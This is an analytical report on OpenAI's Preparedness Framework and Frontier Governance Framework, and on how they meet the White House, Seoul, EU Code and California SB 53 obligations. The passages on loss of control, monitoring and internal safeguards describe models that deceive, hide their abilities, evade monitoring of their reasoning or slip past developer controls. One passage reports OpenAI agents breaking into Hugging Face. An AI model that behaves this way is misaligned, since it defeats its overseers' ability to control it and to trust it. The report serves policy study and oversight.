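# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its compliance with the White House and Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

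## The framework and the four sets of obligations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy for deciding when one of its AI models is dangerous enough to need special protections, and what those protections must be. The first version came out in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Over the same years, governments began to ask AI companies for documents of this kind. Companies first made voluntary promises, to the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Laws followed, with the EU's AI Act (and its accompanying Code of Practice) and California's SB 53. OpenAI has presented its framework, and since May 2026 a companion document called the Frontier Governance Framework, as meeting these obligations.

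Saying that OpenAI "complies" can mean three things: that it published the document it owed (publication), that the rules in the document are good enough to control the risks (adequacy), or that it did what the document commits it to (adherence). A company can meet one of these standards and fail another, for example by fully following a weak framework or by publishing a strong one and ignoring it.

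### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", and tests for it before major releases, if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Three capabilities met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself). The first version (OpenAI, 2023) also tracked persuasion, nuclear and radiological threats, and a broader category called model autonomy. The second version leaves persuasion to other company policies. Nuclear threats and most of autonomy are now "research categories", which OpenAI studies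 without setting thresholds for them.

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented kind of route. In biology, High means giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or running the whole engineering process without human intervention. For self-improvement, High means a boost equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

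What a High result triggers depends on the category:

- **Biological and chemical:** security controls against theft of the model, and safeguards against misuse before outside users get access. These can include training the model to refuse, monitoring users and vetting customers.
- **Cybersecurity:** the same two, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside OpenAI. These are protections against a model that deceives, hides its abilities or works against its developer's intentions.
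- **AI self-improvement:** security controls only.

The cybersecurity entry is ambiguous. OpenAI's description of the risk ties the danger of a model getting past technical safeguards to "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The matching list of safeguards doesn't include this condition. The entry can therefore be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for every High cybersecurity model in large-scale internal use, or only for those that are sufficiently autonomous.

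If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had specified none, and it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

The decision process starts with automated tests, with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that the model did or did not cross the threshold, or ask for deeper study. If the model crossed it, a Safeguards Report then describes how the harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group judges whether the safeguards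 "sufficiently" minimize the risk and makes a recommendation.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk and act without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may test models or safeguards when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

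The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

### The White House commitments (July 2023)

A company could have kept all its promises to the White House without writing a safety framework. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises, five of which have little to do with such a framework: sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated audio and images, researching societal risks such as bias, and building AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

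The other three commitments come closer. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological and cyber risks and to models that copy themselves. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests. These promises cover only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. No commitment on the list sets a danger threshold or requires a company to hold a model back, whatever the tests find.

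OpenAI nevertheless described its first Preparedness Framework as another way to meet these commitments. That description is fair with regard to testing, though the framework went beyond what the company had promised.

The commitments are voluntary, and the text specifies no enforcer or penalty. They run until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whether a state or European law would count.

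### The Seoul commitments (May 2024)

Ten months later, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), OpenAI, which already had a safety framework, and 15 other companies promised to publish one focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company must also state what it will do if that happens, and continue only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no mitigation is enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government added in its announcement that companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home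 governments as appropriate, before releasing the thresholds.

The companies also promise to adhere to the commitments on risk, to be publicly transparent about how they implement them (with exceptions for sensitive commercial information), and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing adherence. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

OpenAI's thresholds fit the Seoul commitments reasonably well, since OpenAI may not release a High model without sufficient safeguards. The clause on competitors fits less well, because it allows the required level of protection to change with what other companies do, whereas the Seoul text commits a company to keeping risk below a threshold set in advance. These commitments are also voluntary, and no authority can fine a company for breaking them.

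### The EU Code of Practice (July 2025)

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, and OpenAI has signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies may prove compliance in other ways. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

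The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the drafters wrote in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

Under this chapter, a company adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework. For the main risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the protections each tier calls for. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. The company chooses the criteria but must justify them. It only partly chooses which risks to cover. Xinhua's *EU to expand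 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, but the 2025 Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion, the nearest equivalent.

The Code also requires the company to assess both whether its framework suits the risks and whether it has followed the framework, recording any lapses and the reasons for them. It must do this at least every 12 months, and sooner after events such as a serious incident that reveals shortcomings.

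A second document, the model report, is required for each model and is due at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the results of all relevant tests with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and attach any available reports by outside evaluators. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the rest. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

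Deadlines for serious incidents run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. They are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of fundamental-rights law.

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. They must publish a summary only if, and as far as, one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

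The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers since 2 August 2026 include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

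### California's SB 53 (September 2025)

*California SB 53* (2025) is a statute, so it applies to the companies it covers whether or not they sign it. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

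Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response, and risks from models used inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

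California's SB 53 covers a much wider range of risks than OpenAI's framework does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. The statute also covers nuclear and radiological weapons and models that evade their developer's control, which the 2025 Preparedness Framework treats mainly as research categories.

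The developer publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarizing the risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps taken under the framework. A system card, the safety report that OpenAI already issues with its models, can serve as the transparency report. The developer also sends summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

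A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers theft of model weights, tampering with them or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A serious cyberattack that injured nobody could therefore have to be reported within five days under the EU's rules but not at all under California's.

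Finally, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each of these violations carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

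### What each obligation reaches

| | Publication | Adequacy | Adherence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Model reports, no framework | No standard for a framework | No framework to follow | None |
| Seoul | Framework by February 2025 | Thresholds and a plan for crossing them | Promised | None |
| EU Code | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | State of the art, risks acceptable | Yearly self-assessment | Commission, under the AI Act: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
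| SB 53 | Full framework, with limited redactions | Ten subjects, few minimum standards | Legal duty | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation |

European officials can question whether a framework is good enough, but outsiders may see only a summary. Under California's SB 53, anyone can read the framework, but the state has little say over its quality. For example, a developer must describe how it approaches thresholds but can set them more or less where it likes.

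SB 53 then requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the wording matters. A promise to apply a named safeguard before release is easy to check. It is much harder to show that OpenAI broke a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because the framework leaves that judgment to the company's leadership. OpenAI can also loosen a rule for the future if it publishes the change and its reasons in time, but it cannot lawfully keep the rule on its website, break it, and mislead the public about having followed it.

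## How OpenAI says it meets the obligations

OpenAI has regularly published accounts of how it meets these obligations. The accounts show which rules OpenAI has accepted, and anyone can confirm that it has published a framework by reading it. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI follows the rules, because it chooses which tests and decisions to describe and readers usually can't see the rest. Statements made since January 2026 deserve somewhat more weight, because SB 53 penalizes materially misleading ones.

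### The voluntary promises, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI (2023) first described how it was meeting the White House commitments three months after making them, in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Some of the evidence is easy to check, such as the system cards that OpenAI published for the image generator DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's ability to interpret images before it added either to ChatGPT. Other evidence predated the commitments, including the main example of red-teaming, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, in March 2023. Testers had found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of weapons-related research, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had found early versions ineffective at copying themselves.

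On labelling AI-generated images, OpenAI reported only a detector for DALL-E 3 images that it was still testing internally. In the update, OpenAI also said it planned to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to aligning superintelligent AI, but readers had no way to check this.

Two months later, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it counted toward the same promises. OpenAI would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safety measures. It would deploy a model only if the second score was medium or lower, and would not develop it further if that score was critical.

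On the day of the Seoul commitments, OpenAI (2024) described them as "aligning with steps we have already taken". It had already published a framework, as the commitments required. For the other commitments, it listed ten existing practices rather than addressing each one. It said, for example, that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. It also conceded that it would need better security against state attackers and more time for safety testing before major launches.

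The fullest account of this period is OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris summit in February 2025. By then OpenAI had agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which had tested its o1 models, and had worked with the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research. All four tested models, but the update doesn't mention any outsider checking whether OpenAI followed its own framework, a point companies are asked to address in the Seoul text. OpenAI also lists six system cards in the update and promises a seventh, for the research agent "deep research", before it would "expand access" to the agent, which suggests that some users already had the product without the card.

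In its Paris update of February 2025, OpenAI wrote that scoring models before and after safety measures enabled it to verify that the measures had reduced risk to acceptable levels. In April, in the change log of the second Preparedness Framework, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. A model that refuses to answer a test question may still answer someone who knows how to get around the refusal. OpenAI may well have described its practice accurately in February, but a reader who took the update as evidence that the safeguards worked would have relied on a method that the company abandoned two months later.

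### From promises to law

In 2025, the year it signed the EU Code of Practice, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules in place of the state's own. Following one set of rules is cheaper than following several, but the requirements differ. The Code requires at most a public summary of a company's safety framework, so if California had accepted it as a full substitute, the public could have lost access to the framework itself.

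SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It is unclear which document served as its SB 53 framework between those dates. In the May announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but did not identify an earlier document for California.

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework is the natural candidate for the framework SB 53 requires. It was public throughout, and it covers thresholds, safeguards, security, internal governance and outside testing, but it fits the statute poorly in other respects. Its threshold for severe harm is far higher than California's, and while it requires staff to be on call for security incidents, it has no procedure for recognizing and reporting the "critical safety incidents" that SB 53 defines. Which document counts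 as the required framework may determine whether a lapse in early 2026 broke the law.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework contains

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the EU public summary of a separate safety framework that goes to the AI Office. It therefore has to be complete enough to satisfy SB 53, although it is only a summary for EU purposes. Where it is vague, European officials may have details that the public in California does not.

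The document applies to models that count as frontier models under SB 53 or as models with systemic risk under the AI Act. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each except harmful manipulation.

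| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Help no better than public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small organizations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
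| CBRN | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat alone |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |
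| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but it publishes no test scores for them. As under the Preparedness Framework, automated tests feed into a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, which is the kind of safety margin the EU Code requires.

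OpenAI is less specific about what it will do when a model reaches a tier. It promises to tailor its safeguards to the model, and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers or estimate when its models will reach a higher one. The Code requires both, and OpenAI may include them in the version for the AI Office.

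For each covered model, OpenAI writes a "Safety and Security Model Report", which also serves as the transparency report under SB 53, and publishes details in a system card or similar document at launch. It will update the report if it has reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether an update is needed. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

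The section on incidents is mostly an outline. OpenAI has an internal response plan under which staff assess a possible incident, investigate its cause and decide whether the law requires a report. Reports of problems can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI promises to meet "the required deadlines" but doesn't list them or give examples of incidents it would consider reportable. It also doesn't commit to consulting outside experts, saying only that it "may" seek their input on risks and safeguards.

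OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally responsible for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the framework. Material changes go to the Irish company's board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year. If an assessment reveals a failure to follow the EU Code, OpenAI will write and carry out a plan to correct it, but the document contains no matching promise for California.

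### How it differs from the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI says that the newer document meets "baseline legal requirements" and that the Preparedness Framework is the company's own approach, which sometimes goes further. This account is accurate on only some points.

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework starts at "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would meet only the second threshold. The newer figures nearly match SB 53's, but the statute counts both deaths and serious injuries toward its threshold of 50. An attack that badly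 injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's figure. This looks more like loose drafting than an attempt to narrow the law, since OpenAI also states that its "systemic" risks include all catastrophic risks under SB 53.

The newer list of categories is longer too, although part of the difference is in name only. Nuclear and radiological threats are back on the list, but OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, the only ones of the four that Tiers 2 and 3 describe. OpenAI repeats its 2025 argument that people outside classified work can't fully study nuclear weapons development. Loss of control is a more substantial addition. Deception and most kinds of autonomy had no thresholds in 2025 and now have tiers, though OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. AI self-improvement, a tracked category in the Preparedness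 Framework, is now treated as one of several possible causes of loss of control.

The Frontier Governance Framework's wording for Tiers 2 and 3 in cyber offense and CBRN closely follows the Preparedness Framework's wording for High and Critical. However, the Frontier Governance Framework omits the list of safeguards for High models and the explicit halt at Critical. OpenAI may approve continued development if it decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

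The Preparedness Framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and it lets the company select a model for testing partway through development. The newer document covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

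These differences affect what California can enforce. The stricter rules on halting development and on internal agents are in the document that OpenAI has not designated as its SB 53 framework. The duty to comply with a published framework applies most clearly to the designated document, which is newer and vaguer. However, OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could break the law wherever it appeared.

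### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Persuasion is an example of a subject that OpenAI removed and an outside rule brought back. In the 2023 framework, a model reached the high level if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described the critical-level ability as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy. It still listed persuasion as a risk in its Paris update of February 2025.

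Two months later OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed systemic or societal solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

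The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excuses OpenAI, and pointed to the old critical threshold. This is a strong reply to the claim about severity, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could presumably cause harm on the scale of the framework's other categories. OpenAI would have a better case on measurement, another of its criteria for tracking a capability, since a laboratory test of persuasion may reveal little about how a model would affect an election.

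OpenAI then included harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, as a risk that the EU rules cover. It calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no tiers. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not yet for this one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better for manipulation than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on many accounts acting together, which OpenAI can see only once people are using the model. But monitoring after release can't inform the decision to release, which the Code requires a company to justify.

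### Plans for the framework and for the law

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework again. It had just dealt with a break-in by its agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, and it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It would revise the document to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. It intended to involve outside organizations but gave no date for the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as already under way.

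OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the document. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools; previously it had monitored only some of this work. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Neither framework contains these rules, so OpenAI could relax them without amending either.

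On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. It had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before that point, and the post still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore applied the Critical threshold for the first time under a text it already considered insufficient. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release, much as the August plan proposed. The post appears to describe current practice rather than update the framework, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new edition by early December 2026.

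By early June 2026, OpenAI had moved from asking California to accept other governments' rules to proposing national rules like California's. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on state safety laws and for a stronger role for CAISI, the federal body that evaluates advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the plan would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, into federal law. The positions are compatible, since either would leave OpenAI with fewer sets of rules to follow.

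One objection to extending SB 53 nationally is that it would burden OpenAI's smaller rivals. OpenAI already has the frameworks, safety staff and system cards, while a smaller company would have to pay for them out of much lower revenue. A national law that kept SB 53's revenue cutoff for the heaviest duties would spare most start-ups those duties, but a lower cutoff could give OpenAI an advantage over them.

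## What outside scorings of the framework and the promises found

Since February 2025, several outside groups have published scores for OpenAI and its rivals, each using a fixed list of questions. OpenAI has less influence over these scores than over its own progress reports, because the groups choose the questions and apply the same ones to every company. OpenAI usually ranks first or second among AI companies, but its scores range from 33% to 83%, and one group of researchers concluded that its framework guarantees nothing.

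### The White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight promises of 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or runs a program to detect insider threats. Two of them answered every question independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

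OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 24, Google had 23, and the average company scored 53%. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their answers, so a one-point lead means little, but scoring error is much less likely to explain the gap between OpenAI and the average. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every risk that the commitments list, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

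OpenAI lost points on five questions:

- having a program to detect insider threats
- reporting its flagship model's limitations
- reporting the uses for which the model is suitable
- empowering its trust and safety team
- helping citizens understand AI, where no company earned the point

A lost point means the researchers found too little public evidence. OpenAI might run an insider-threat program and keep quiet about it for security reasons. Those reasons don't excuse the points lost on the two questions about reporting, because OpenAI had promised to publish that information. Those lost points are the study's best evidence that OpenAI fell short, although scorers can reasonably differ on how much a company must write about a model's limitations.

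In other respects the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a minimal step toward a promise even if the company also worked against it. They also couldn't tell whether a company acted because of the promise or would have done so anyway. And since the White House never asked for a safety framework, we can learn very little about the Preparedness Framework from a score of 83%.

### The text of the framework

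Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, graded the written frameworks of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (it doesn't mention the subject) to 100% (it couldn't do better), and gave more credit for firm commitments than for phrases like "we may consider".

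Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The four dimensions count equally toward the total:

| | OpenAI | Highest company | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% |
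| Overall | 33% | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% |

OpenAI largely met the criterion that a framework should cover the risks already known from research, scoring 63%, the highest of any company. Stelling and colleagues credited it for dividing the danger of autonomous models into four parts: acting alone over long periods, hiding abilities in tests, copying themselves and undermining safeguards. However, all four are only research categories in the 2025 framework, so they have no thresholds. OpenAI earned the score for naming the risks, and could have earned much of it without a plan for controlling them.

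Neither OpenAI nor any other company scored above 10% on the criterion for unknown risks. To meet it, a framework must commit the company to looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, for example by letting testers explore a model without a fixed target. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability apply only to risks that someone has already identified. This gap also matters for the EU Code of Practice, which calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior.

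The criteria describe what an established high-risk industry would be expected to document, so OpenAI's score of 33% doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would still get only 51%. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for clear thresholds that are far too high. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

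### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, asked how little the framework would let OpenAI do. They used a method from the study of how objects shape behavior, such as how a speed bump discourages fast driving or a locked gate prevents entry. The method sorts each passage of a policy by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. A company can avoid the action unless the policy demands it.

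Outside analysts found no demands in the framework. It requests tests for a few risks, which fall under only three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. The analysts also cite the chief executive's power to overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group, and a line asking the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board "may" reverse a decision but doesn't have to review any.

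The researchers also argue that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm. They cite the 2025 version, which dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical role. OpenAI had earlier released o1 with a Medium rating for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion.

Parts of this criticism have good answers. Any system of thresholds leaves some models below the threshold, and not prohibiting their release is closer to allowing it than to encouraging it. The 2023 version also permitted the release of models rated Medium. The count of three categories out of 24 is a little unfair too, since the framework deals only with severe harm and the catalogue includes subjects such as unequal performance across groups. OpenAI tests for bias, false statements and other problems outside the framework, as Coggins and colleagues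 acknowledge.

The paper's claim that nothing in the framework is a demand rests partly on the observation that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". This argument is too broad, because a statute is also only text until somebody enforces it. The paper appeared in September 2025, before SB 53 began to require large developers to follow their published frameworks. But if the framework lets the chief executive accept a risk against the safety group's advice, doing so complies even with that law. The paper's objection to the chief executive's discretion therefore still applies, and it is the most important one in the paper. OpenAI can reply that somebody has to make the final decision and that the board can overrule it, but the chief executive and the board are both inside the company.

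### The clause on rivals

Coggins and colleagues also rely on the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model. The clause's conditions are fairly strict on paper and include a public announcement and no meaningful rise in overall risk. OpenAI must also share information to show that it is still more protective than the other developer, with the stated purpose of remaining so "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

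There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm while still inconveniencing legitimate users. The announcement would also give critics something to examine.

If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI can satisfy the comparison with safeguards that are only slightly stronger. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because each new model then seems to add less risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the condition is met. If several companies have similar clauses, one reckless release could loosen the rules at all of them.

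Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised the same concern. One wrote of the developers in general that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Stelling and colleagues also warned that if developers measure risk against their competitors, their standards could weaken together.

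### Grades for the company as a whole

The index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and company survey answers up to 3 June. OpenAI came second with a C (2.28 out of 4.3), behind Anthropic's C+ (2.66). OpenAI's best grade was a B- for sharing information, and its worst was a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its safety framework got a C+. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, make its thresholds measurable, and promise to notify authorities when a model crosses one.

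The previous December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given OpenAI an overall grade of C+. The score then fell only slightly, from 2.31 to 2.28, but that was enough to lower the grade. The institute had meanwhile added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The more serious finding, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put in its headline, is that the leading companies have weakened earlier promises. In OpenAI's case, the reviewers pointed to the clause on rivals.

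The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so another panel might well reach different grades from the same evidence. Some indicators also measure agreement or cooperation with the institute's own work, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now and whether it answered the institute's survey, as OpenAI did.

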